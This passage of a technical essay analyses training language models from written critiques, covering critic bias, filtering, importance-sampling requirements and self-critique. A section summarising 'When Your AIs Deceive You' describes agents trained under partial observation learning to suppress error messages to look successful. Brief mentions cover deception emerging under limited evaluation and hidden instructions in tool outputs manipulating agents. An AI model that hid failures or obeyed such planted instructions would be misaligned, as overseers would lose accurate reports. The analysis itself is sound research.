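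A learner that infers rewards this way counts only the worst flaw in each output. Suppose each flaw should lower the reward by 1. With $\beta = \ln 4$, the prior-weighted target would contain inventions in 10% of its outputs. The learner gives an output with both flaws four times the weight it should have relative to the others. It therefore converges to a distribution with inventions in 21% of outputs, no matter how many more critiques the same critic provides.

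ILF has the same problem, even though it infers no reward, because supervised training raises the probability of the whole refinement, including any flaws the critique did not mention. Suppose the refiner always repairs the flaw named in the critique and changes nothing else. With unlimited critiques, the trained model no longer omits anything, but it still invents something in 24% of its summaries. If adding the missing information also introduces an invention in one case in ten, the figure is 29.6%, almost the same as before training. Selecting the best of five refinements helps little, because the judge checks only whether the refinement follows the critique.

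In this example, a second round with fresh critiques would help, because the retrained model no longer omits anything and the critic can now point out the inventions. This round adds new evidence, unlike the repeated rounds that count the same evidence again.

Tayal and colleagues report that later methods keep the critique in the model's prompt during training. This preserves information about which quality the critic was judging, such as coverage rather than accuracy, but it does not supply judgements the critic never made. Critics who must look for a shortcoming will also rarely write the pure praise that the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues relies on.

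Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, assumed instead that steps a critique didn't mention were unproductive. They had GPT-4 read 20-step stretches of an agent's attempts at tasks such as putting two candles in a drawer in a simulated kitchen, and say whether the agent was on the right track and, if so, which steps had helped. They trained a small model on these answers to label steps as productive or unproductive, then trained the agent to imitate the steps labelled productive. On new kitchen tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 62.6% to 64.1%, and to 74.6% after a round of training on its own attempts in the test environments.

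For imitation, discarding good steps is safer than keeping bad ones, but it still changes the distribution. GPT-4 is prompted to list helpful steps only if the agent is on the right track, so a helpful step in an otherwise bad stretch goes unlisted. If two steps would help equally from the same position, but GPT-4 lists one 90% of the time and the other 30%, imitation triples the ratio of the first to the second.

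More complete critiques take annotators longer to write. On the study's development set, a critique took 182 seconds on average, an ideal summary 196 and a choice between two summaries 62, excluding times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. The difference between a critique and an ideal summary is only about one and a half times its standard error, so critiques were hardly faster to write than ideal summaries. A second flaw in the same summary should take less time to describe than a flaw in a new one, because the annotator has already read the post.

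### Tasks that drop out

Filtering can leave few prompts even when the original set was large. In the code experiment by Chen and colleagues, tasks dropped out at several stages.

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Whole benchmark (MBPP) | 974 |
| All 30 sampled programs failed | 321 |
| Annotation passed quality checks | 195 |
| Assigned to the final model's training split | 128 |
| At least one refinement passed the tests | 78 |

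The quality checks required a correct critique and a human repair that passed the tests and changed less than half of the program. The final training set therefore lacked the tasks that were hardest to repair, in addition to those the model could already sometimes solve. The drop from 195 to 128 is only partly a loss, because some annotations belonged to other splits.

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ yields a refinement that passes every filter. Training then uses the prompt distribution

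$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)\propto p(x)\,s(x).$$

A model flexible enough to fit every prompt separately would still learn the right distribution wherever $s(x)$ is positive, given enough data. Where $s(x)$ is zero, the loss has no term for $x$, so the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from other prompts. Real models share parameters across prompts, so they also fit the most frequent prompts more closely than the rest.

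The filter probably favoured simple bugs, because Chen and colleagues found that the refiner succeeded less often when the critique covered more bugs. Suppose that 96 of the 128 tasks had one bug and 32 had three, and that the refiner repaired 72 of the first group and 6 of the second, for the observed total of 78. Tasks with three bugs would then make up 25% of the critiques but only 8% of the training set.

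The 100 test tasks had no such filter, so the ten-point improvement shows that some of what the model learned carried over to ordinary tasks. But the experiment cannot show what the 50 unrepaired tasks would have added, because even the comparison model trained on human repairs used only the same 78 tasks, although annotators had written working repairs for the other 50. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques behind the final model, of which 44 trained the refiner and 78 led to the final model's training programs. Including the 50 critiques that led to no training program, the total is 172.

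### How many refinements the weights need

Even exact importance weights correct for the difference between $q$ and $p^*$ only if the sample is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws this takes is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)\big),$$

provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the target. This is about 150 draws at a divergence of 5 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. Five draws reach the threshold only up to about 1.6 nats. Nobody has measured the divergence for summaries, but an average of 0.1 nats per token would add up to 4.8 nats over 48 tokens, which requires about 120 refinements.

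The theorem also covers self-normalised weights, which ILF's derivation uses. When the sample size is far below the threshold, the sample almost always lacks the high-weight outputs that make up most of the target. Self-normalisation then gives all the probability to outputs that the target rarely produces. At 10 nats, the theorem implies that this happens with five draws at least 98% of the time.

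For long texts, this requirement is much smaller than one based on the variance of the weights. In the earlier example of a student and teacher with slightly different token probabilities, the variance-based requirement was 430 draws for 100 tokens and $2\times10^{26}$ for 1,000. The KL divergence gives 17 and about $2\times10^{12}$, and the second is still too many to be practical. Under a more precise threshold from Beh and colleagues, the number of draws has to be much larger than the weight of a typical output from the target. If those weights vary widely, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws are too few.

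*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same theorem to derive an error bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so even after the number of draws reaches the threshold, halving the bound takes 16 times as many. The actual error may fall faster, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their bounds tight.

More prompts do not make up for too few refinements per prompt. Even if a developer has unlimited prompts that all behave like the running example, uses the exact importance weights, and normalises them within each prompt, what the trained model converges to still depends on the number of refinements per prompt.

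| Refinements per prompt | A | B | C | Forward KL from target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.284 | 0.159 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.370 | 0.131 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0 |

With one refinement, normalisation always sets the weight to 1, so the model learns $q$. Five refinements remove most of the error here, but only because $q$ was already close to the target.

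It is hard to tell from the sample whether it is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance measured in the sample is unreliable for this purpose. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on how uneven the normalised weights $\hat w_i$ are:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{N}{\exp\big(\sum_i \hat w_i\log(N\hat w_i)\big)}.$$

If one of five refinements has 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is 1.6. A low effective size is a warning, but five refinements that all miss the important outputs can still have equal weights and therefore a high effective size. ILF cannot use this check because it never computes its true weights. Drawing more refinements only makes its selection stricter.

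### When a critique spreads too far

With too few prompts, critiques may also leave unclear when a correction applies. For example, the request to drop "committed" is consistent with a rule against describing relationships in ways the post does not support, but also with a rule against ever using the word. Distinguishing the two rules requires critiques of outputs for other posts.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with general instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They found that models that followed such feedback more closely also tended to change more on unrelated prompts. Putting the feedback in the prompt also changed how models responded to unrelated requests.

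Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 write prompts to which the feedback applies and similar-looking prompts to which it doesn't. If the feedback is to give Python answers without explanations, for example, it doesn't apply to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. A third set contains unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. The model learns to prefer its revised answer to its original one on prompts where the feedback applies, and trains on its original answers to the other two sets.

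This gives each group of prompts a different target. Let $\pi_+$ be the distribution of revised answers. With $\beta$ as inverse temperature, the optimum that Stephan and colleagues derive for prompts within the feedback's scope is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

This is a prior-weighted target whose reward is the log-ratio of the two distributions. At $\beta = 1$ it equals $\pi_+$, and a larger $\beta$ exaggerates the revision. For all other prompts, the target is $\pi_0$.

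C3PO followed the feedback about as well as methods that put it in the prompt, and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. But it uses GPT-4 to classify which prompts the feedback applies to. If that classification is wrong, the method will converge to the wrong behaviour on the affected prompts. A critic could settle doubtful cases by labelling a few borderline prompts.

### Signs and remedies

| Shortage | Sign | Remedy |
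|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Much larger gains on training prompts than on new ones | Critique outputs for new prompts |
| Tasks lost to filtering | Repair rates differ between types of task | Draw more refinements for failed tasks, or use human repairs |
| Critiques that spread too far | Outputs change on prompts outside a critique's scope | Add nearby prompts with their original outputs |
| Too few outputs per prompt | New outputs for old prompts draw new kinds of complaint | Sample more outputs per prompt, and look for suspected flaws |
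| One flaw named per output | A second critic finds further flaws in the same output | Ask about each type of flaw, and critique the refinements |
| Too few refinements | Results change when the number of draws doubles | Draw more, with weights that include $q$, or improve the refiner |

Flaws that only one critique mentions can be used to estimate how often further critiques will name new ones. If 50 of 5,000 critiques name such a flaw, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, suggests that about 1% of further critiques will name a new flaw. The estimate covers only flaws that critics would mention, not those they see but leave out.

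At 182 seconds each, 5,000 critiques take about 250 hours of annotators' time, and a second set for the same posts would take nearly as long again. But generating additional refinements takes only computing time.

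## Critiques with a systematic bias

More data cures most of these shortages, but it does not cure an error that the critic repeats. Suppose that a critic's comments amount to a score, which equals the true quality of the output plus a fixed error $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ such scores has a mean squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bias and noise terms are equal at 25 critiques. Thousands more critiques would remove almost all of the noise but would not reduce the bias.

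Some biases do no harm. A strict critic who praises every output half as often as a lenient one leads to the same posterior, because normalisation cancels any factor that all outputs share. A bias does harm when it varies between outputs and so changes which of them look better.

### When more praise makes the model worse

In an invented example, A is the right answer, B is a wrong one, and the starting model prefers A by 4 to 1. Perhaps because B sounds more confident, a biased critic praises it 60% of the time and A only 40% of the time. Conditioning on $n$ independent praises gives

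$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}=\frac14\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^n.$$

The table compares this critic with a noisy one, who praises A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

| Praises | Share of A, biased critic | Share of A, noisy critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 4 | 44% | 95% |
| 10 | 6% | 99.6% |

With the biased critic, B becomes the favourite at the fourth praise and reaches about 94% at the tenth. The noisy critic also makes many mistakes, but repetition filters them out because they do not favour B. Repeated praise can come from several critics with the same bias or from online rounds of feedback-conditional training. A developer who tracked only the critic's approval would see it rise from 44% to 59% of outputs and miss the sharp fall in accuracy.

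### Where a posterior with the wrong likelihood ends up

The table assumes that every critique is favourable. Given a real mix of favourable and unfavourable critiques, a learner reaches the same wrong conclusion more slowly. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that A is right and that B is right, and its likelihood assumes that critics praise right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. This likelihood is wrong for the biased critic.

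Let $P_0$ be the distribution that the critiques really come from, and $p_\eta$ the distribution that hypothesis $\eta$ predicts. With finitely many hypotheses, independent critiques and finite divergences, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac1n\log\frac{P(\eta_1\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(\eta_2\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,p_{\eta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,p_{\eta_1}).$$

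The learner comes to favour the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, and the odds for that hypothesis grow exponentially with the number of critiques. If the learner reads critiques of A, "A is right" has a divergence of 0.081 nats per critique and "B is right" has a divergence of zero. On average, 17 critiques are enough to offset the 4-to-1 prior in favour of A. After 100 critiques, the learner favours B in about 96% of cases.

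Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this situation in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on a limited set of parameter values, which may contain more than one value, and it need not converge within that set. For example, if a critic praises A exactly half the time, both hypotheses are equally far from the data, and the log-odds follow a random walk. After thousands of critiques, the learner will usually be almost certain of one hypothesis, but which one is random.

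There are many possible hypotheses about what people want. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, covered models with infinitely many dimensions. Their theorem requires independent data from one distribution, and a hypothesis $P^*$ whose KL divergence from $P_0$ is finite and as small as the model allows. The prior must give enough probability to the neighbourhood of $P^*$, and the set of hypotheses must not be too complex. With a technical bound on likelihood ratios, these conditions imply that the posterior concentrates around $P^*$ as data accumulate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave a simpler proof of a similar result. They also showed by example that the posterior may not concentrate around $P^*$ even if the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood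 of $P^*$.

Here "closest" refers to the distribution of critiques. The learner settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what the critic writes, which can be far from what the developer wants. But a wrong likelihood is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve. Similarly, a learner that expects critics to be right 90% of the time when they are right only 60% of the time will become overconfident but still settle on the right answer, because it has misjudged the amount of noise and not its direction.

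These theorems apply to a fixed batch of critiques. During training, changes to the model affect which outputs the critic sees next, so the data are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

### Why critiques alone cannot expose a bias

In the example, "B is right" fits the critiques perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal a problem. This holds more generally. Consider two worlds. In the first, the developer wants outputs with a high reward $R_1$ and the critic is biased. In the second, the developer wants a high reward $R_2$ and the critic is unbiased. Suppose that the two critics respond identically:

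$$p_1(f\mid x,y)=p_2(f\mid x,y)\quad\text{for every } x,\ y \text{ and } f.$$

It is easy to construct such a pair. Take any biased critic and let $R_2$ be the reward that its comments would express if they were unbiased. Now let a training procedure choose outputs by any rule $a$ that depends only on the history so far, $h_{<i}$. For a given prompt, a history $h$ of $n$ outputs and critiques has probability

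$$P(h\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}a(y_i\mid x,h_{<i})\;p(f_i\mid x,y_i).$$

Every factor is the same in both worlds, so the trained model has the same distribution in both. If the targets differ, the procedure cannot be consistent for both. By the triangle inequality, in at least one world its average total variation distance from the target is at least half the distance between the two targets. With two possible answers and $\beta = \ln 4$, the reward-only targets are $(0.8, 0.2)$ if A is right and $(0.2, 0.8)$ if B is right. The distance between them is 0.6, so every procedure has an average distance of at least 0.3 from one of them.

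Asking the critic whether it is biased does not help if the two critics would also give the same answer to that question. The argument also applies to HELiX, which is why Xu and colleagues have to assume unbiased feedback.

A model that critiques itself is more limited, because its critiques depend only on the prompt, its parameters and random numbers, and so add no information about the developer's aim to what the parameters already contain. Self-critique can still help, because a model may detect a mistake that it could not avoid while writing. But if the same false belief shapes both the answer and the standard for judging it, further rounds of self-critique will not catch the error. Tayal and colleagues cite experiments in which self-correction got worse when the critic shared the generator's blind spots, especially in smaller models.

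### What outside evidence can settle

A developer needs an observation whose distribution differs between the two worlds to tell them apart. For code, a test can provide one, because whether a program passes doesn't depend on the critic's judgment. But tests miss some errors, and Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive an accurate error report and still misidentify the cause. Many qualities people want in a summary have no test.

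Known-answer items work for more kinds of task. The developer gives the critic outputs whose quality is already established and counts its mistakes. In the example, a biased critic would praise about 40 of 100 correct answers, and a merely noisy one would praise about 60. If the developer classes a critic as biased when it praises fewer than 50, the classification is wrong less than 3% of the time.

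In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built such items on a large scale. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Raters could then check whether a critique mentioned the bug. The method depends on critics treating inserted bugs like natural ones, but McAleese and colleagues concede that the inserted bugs were harder to spot and on average more severe.

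A second critic that makes different errors can also help detect bias. If two critics who are supposed to share an aim consistently disagree, at least one of them is biased, though the disagreement does not show which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two critics can share a bias. According to Tayal and colleagues, debate between models helps only if the models are genuinely diverse, and current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-model strategies.

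### Critics who see only part of what happened

A critic of an agent that installs software may see only a log, whereas a critic of a summary can read the whole post. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed how such a limited view affects training on human comparisons. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training on unlimited comparisons then produces a policy that maximises how good its work looks to the evaluator.

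Lang and colleagues' main theorem describes how such a policy can fail, assuming that each sequence of events always produces the same observations. A policy that is optimal for the evaluator but not in reality must differ from a truly optimal policy in at least one of two ways. It may look better by making the evaluator overestimate its results more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its results, which they call overjustification.

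In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software and can suppress error messages. When the log shows no output, the evaluator does not know whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely enough to have hidden a failure, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing output, the agent learns to produce a long log, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read one.

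The bias comes from wrong beliefs about the agent. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knew the exact policy would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. During repeated training, an evaluator whose level of suspicion was right for the starting model may therefore become too trusting once the model has learned to hide errors. As evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the situation or had little time.

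Written critiques contain more information than comparisons. A critic can write "never suppress error messages" without knowing whether the agent did so. That would tell the agent what the critic wants, but the next time a log showed no errors, the critic would still have to guess whether the agent had suppressed them.

### Invented flaws and obedient refiners

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find mistakes in code. It caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also flagged trivial issues and non-existent bugs far more often than they did. Training reduced this rate compared with ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called it "quite high". These models are now dated, but the trade-off may persist, since a critique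 with more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false claim.

False complaints can persuade people too. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, human reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated these answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from CriticGPT flagging weaker answers and pointing out real faults, but the comparison doesn't rule out that some of the faults reviewers accepted were false.

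More recent critics also invent flaws, as Kara and Ersoy's did in 2026 when it rejected a correct answer about integer solutions.

How much damage this does depends on the refiner. Suppose that in each round the critic and refiner turn a wrong program into a right one with probability $r$ and break a right one with probability $h$, and that the model learns to reproduce the refinements exactly. Without tests or other selection, the share of right programs converges to

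$$c=\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

Suppose a critic finds 80% of faults and invents a fault in 30% of correct programs. If half the rewrites of faulty programs repair them and half the rewrites of correct programs break them, then $r = 0.4$, $h = 0.15$ and the limit is $c = 73\%$. Accuracy rises for a model that starts at 60% and falls for one that starts at 85%. A more thorough critic that finds 90% of faults but invents one in half of the correct programs lowers the limit to 64%.

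Tayal and colleagues warn, citing work from 2024, that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. ILF encourages this because it judges refined summaries by whether they incorporate the critique. Making the refiner less likely to follow critiques in general does not solve the problem. If it ignores half of them at random, $r$ and $h$ both halve and the limit stays at 73%. If it ignores half of the false complaints and none of the true ones, the limit rises to 84%. The refiner therefore needs some way to check a complaint, such as running the program.

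Some wrong critiques are deliberate, and averaging cannot remove an error that an attacker chooses. Tayal and colleagues cite work in which hidden instructions in responses from external software manipulated agents.

### A judge that lost to a ruler

Human critics also have biases, likely including one related to length. In their 2023 summarisation study, Scheurer and colleagues tested several rules for choosing one of five refinements. The table shows how often human evaluators ranked the chosen refinement above a random one, with standard errors of about three points.

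| Rule | Better than a random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |
| Model judge, best single wording of the question | 58.0% |
| Model judge, average of five wordings | 56.0% |
| Model judge, worst single wording | 50.0% |
| Embedding closest to the critique | 48.3% |

Scheurer and colleagues used the averaged judge throughout and describe it as the best performer, but choosing the longest refinement did nine points better. They call length a task-specific heuristic, so they may have meant that the judge was the best general method.

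Longer refinements may have been better, since most critiques asked for missing information, or the evaluators may have liked length for its own sake. The ranking fits both explanations, as expected from the argument about two worlds. Researchers could test which is right by padding summaries without adding information, or by comparing summaries of equal length.

Agreement between annotators measures noise in their judgements, but it does not rule out a shared bias, which also raises agreement. On selected comparisons from the same study, two annotators agreed 70% of the time. If each independently recognises the better summary with probability $a$, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which gives $a \approx 0.82$. This is close to the 81% rate at which annotators agreed with the researchers. But annotators who independently chose the longer summary 82% of the time would agree with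 one another just as often.

Selection would amplify a preference for longer refinements. If their lengths are roughly normally distributed, the longest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Repeated rounds would increase the length further until it reached a limit. Luo and colleagues saw the opposite drift when praise for conciseness made answers shorter and shorter.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, distinguish a judge's choice of criteria from how rigorously it applies them. Applying criteria more rigorously reduces noise but doesn't correct a wrong criterion. They trained judges on annotators' short explanations of their preferences, and these judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate on subjective categories than judges trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. This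 training transfers the annotators' criteria to the judge, including any bias in them.

### How far corrections go

A small bias may be tolerable after one round of critique but can dominate after many. Suppose that the logarithm of each output's chance of praise is within $\epsilon$ of its unbiased value. After conditioning on $n$ praises, the KL divergence between the biased and unbiased results is at most $2n\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.1 nats after one praise and 2 nats after twenty.

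Xu and colleagues give a similar guarantee for regret. If the true hypothesis fits the critiques worse than the best-fitting one by at most $\Delta$ on average, the bound on regret gains a term that grows by about $\sqrt\Delta$ per round. Because of the square root, keeping the extra loss below 0.1 requires $\Delta \le 0.01$, even before constants. In the example of A and B, suppose the verifier assigns a hypothesis a loss of 1 for each critique that contradicts it. The true hypothesis then has an average loss of 0.6 and the false one 0.4, so $\Delta = 0.2$. The extra term is about 0.45 per round, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1, so the guarantee is of little use for a bias this large.

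A developer who knows the critic's error rates can correct even a large bias. Let $p_R$ and $p_W$ be the critic's chances of praising right and wrong answers, and let $m$ be the observed rate of praise. The share of right answers is then

$$r=\frac{m-p_W}{p_R-p_W}.$$

With $p_R = 0.4$ and $p_W = 0.6$, praise counts as evidence against an answer. The correction fails if the two rates are equal and magnifies mistakes if they are close. Here, if both assumed rates are 0.05 too high, the estimate shifts by 0.25. Detecting the direction of the bias took about 100 known answers, but estimating $r$ for a group of right answers with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 2,400. The rates must also hold for the outputs the developer wants to correct.

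Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Let the matrix $B$ contain the evaluator's beliefs about events given each observation, and let $G$ be the value of each sequence of events. Unlimited comparisons determine $BG$ up to a constant. If some plausible change $G'$ in these values satisfies $BG' = 0$, the learner cannot detect it from comparisons, even when it knows $B$ exactly. For example, if two equally likely events produce the same log and have an average value of 1, both might be worth 1, or one might be worth 5 and the other $-3$. When no such $G'$ exists, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

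Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and training that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback still left the evaluator's values ambiguous. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. They construct another case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than no correction. The correction also requires knowing what evaluators believe, and nobody knows exactly what real people believe. They cite earlier work showing that a learner cannot infer both people's values and their decision-making errors without further assumptions.

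Mixing critics requires less knowledge, but how a developer combines them matters. McAleese and colleagues had contractors edit CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, but they still contained more than critiques written by contractors working alone.

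Suppose the biased critic in the example works alongside a careful one who praises A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the developer pools their critiques without recording who wrote them, the careful critic must write more than a quarter of them for A to be praised more often than B. If the developer instead requires praise from both critics, A gains a factor of $4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 2.7$ over B.

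Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few costly evaluations by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who see only part. The costly evaluations are most valuable as items with known answers, used to test a critic who sees only part. About a hundred would show the direction of the critic's bias, however many critiques the critic has written. If the two kinds of evaluation were pooled instead, the number of costly ones would have to grow in proportion to the total.

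## Critiques that say nothing, and critiques the model does not use

A biased critic pushes the model in the wrong direction, but critiques can also fail to guide the model at all, either because they contain no information about quality or because the refiner ignores informative ones. These two failures look alike to an outside observer, and the model's scores can still rise in both cases.

### Two ways for a critique to have no effect

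In the first failure, the critic is equally likely to write a given critique whatever the output. The likelihood is then flat, and Bayes' rule returns the prior:

$$p(f\mid x,y)=p(f\mid x)\ \text{ for every } y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(y\mid x,f)=\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

If a critic tells every writer to "consider revising for clarity", the critique carries no information about the quality of any particular piece. A feedback-conditional policy trained on such critiques would converge to the starting model whichever critique it is conditioned on, including praise.

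A critique can also depend on the output without being informative about its quality. In the running example, suppose the critic writes "too formal" about 20% of As, 60% of Bs and 30% of Cs. This critique changes the prior of $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ to a posterior of $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. Probability moves from A to B, which are both good summaries, while the bad summary, C, is exactly as likely as before.

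In the second failure, the refiner writes the same thing whatever the critique:

$$p(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)=p(y_1\mid x,y_0)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(y_1\mid x)=\sum_{y_0}\pi_0(y_0\mid x)\,p(y_1\mid x,y_0).$$

The critic has dropped out of the formula, so hiring a better one would change nothing.

Critiques that are uninformative or that the model ignores do not make ILF inconsistent if it uses full importance weights. Without those weights, the model converges to $q\,e^{\beta R}$, where $q$ does not depend on what the critics know.

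Scores still rise because the procedure does more than pass on critiques. In the running example, a reliable judge that keeps the best of five fresh samples removes almost every bad summary without any critiques. A second attempt that starts from a draft may also improve on it. Even an empty critique can work as an instruction that the developer could have put in the prompt. A critic who answers every summary with "Add more detail" has a flat likelihood, but the refiner will write longer summaries.

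### How much of the gain in 2023 came from the critiques

Scheurer and colleagues' summarisation study separates these effects with a condition in which the model was told to improve a summary without seeing the critique. Human evaluators compared the results with the first summaries, and crowd workers judged whether each refinement addressed the critique's most important point.

| Refinement | Better than the first summary | Deals with the main point |
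|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

If 50% means no improvement, the full procedure gained 19.1 points. Rewriting without a critique added 9.4 points, the critique added 4.5 (24% of the gain), and selection added 5.2. But the judge that chose among the five refinements also read the critique, and the experiment did not test selection without it. If selection would have added nothing without the critique, the critique's share rises to 51%. These shares are noisy because the 4.5 points are only about one and a half standard errors from zero, if the conditions with and without a critique are independent samples.

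The refiner clearly used the critiques, but not fully. They raised the share of refinements that addressed the main point by 18.8 percentage points, or six standard errors. Without a critique, 69.2% of refinements missed the main point. Critiques fixed a net 27% of those cases, so the refiner usually failed to follow them when they were needed. If quality improved only through these cases, addressing the main point raised a summary's chance of beating the first one by about 24 percentage points, which made the critiques worth following.

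Summaries that people wrote from scratch addressed the critique's main point 74.0% of the time. In Scheurer and colleagues' dataset, the same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post, so the writers knew the complaint, although Scheurer and colleagues say they had not received the critique. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for a 48-token summary than to the rate people would reach without knowing the critique.

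### What a model can gain from its own critiques

The model improved its summaries without help from a critic, but a coherent model gains nothing, on average, from critiquing itself. This argument is not in the sources, but it needs only the law of total probability.

Suppose a model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being right. It writes a draft $y_0$ and imagines what a critic who knew the right answer $y$ would write about it. Its own uncertainty about $y$ makes the imagined critique a draw from $p(f \mid x,y_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(f \mid x,y_0,y)$. It then revises its belief by Bayes' rule and answers again. Averaged over the critiques it might have imagined, the new answer has the distribution

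$$\sum_f p(f\mid x,y_0)\,\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,p(f\mid x,y_0,y_1)}{p(f\mid x,y_0)}=\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\sum_f p(f\mid x,y_0,y_1)=\pi_0(y_1\mid x).$$

A single simulated critique can change the model's probabilities a lot, but the changes cancel on average. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to A being the right answer and 0.3 to B, and has drafted A. A knowledgeable critic would reject the draft 10% of the time if A is right and 80% of the time if B is right. The model therefore simulates a rejection 31% of the time, which lowers its probability for A to 0.23. The other 69% of the time it simulates approval, which raises that probability to 0.91. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the average is still 0.7.

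If the model's beliefs are well calibrated, its answers are right 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), both before and after self-critique. Critiques from a real critic with the same habits would raise this to 78%, because they depend on the correct answer rather than the model's guess. Always selecting the model's most probable answer also raises accuracy, to 70%, but the model learns nothing and never answers B.

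The remaining way for a model to gain from self-critique is to be incoherent. It may judge answers better than it writes them, so that the probabilities with which it produces answers differ from those it would assign after reading them. Self-critique then moves its outputs towards its own judgement. This can be a real improvement, but it moves the outputs towards the model's standard of quality, which the developer may not share.

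### Evidence on self-critique

The older evidence mostly supports the argument. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* cites two sources for the finding that self-correction without an outside signal does not improve reasoning: *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) and a survey by Kamoi et al. (2024). It also cites work from the same period in which models could not find their reasoning errors but could correct them once told where the errors were. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these studies.

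Results from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable, though the models usually receive some outside information. *Critique-GRPO* tested trained models on problems they had failed in all four attempts, and found that critiques led to correct refinements where the models' spontaneous reflection had not. But even the simplest of its three kinds of critique indicated whether the answer was right. Some of the corrections may also come from the extra attempt. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails four attempts in a row 66% of the time, and still has a 10% chance of solving it on the fifth.

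In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several methods and varied the critic. Their own method, also called MulFeRL, obtains a critique only when an answer checker has rejected all eight attempts at a problem. The model is then given the critique and makes up to two more sets of eight attempts, and it is updated only if the checker accepts some of them. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. GRPO, which uses no critiques, reached 61.24%.

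| Critic | SDPO | Critique prediction | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the model | 60.06% | 59.74% | 61.35% | 65.62% |
| GPT-4o | 61.51% | 62.78% | 63.65% | 68.36% |

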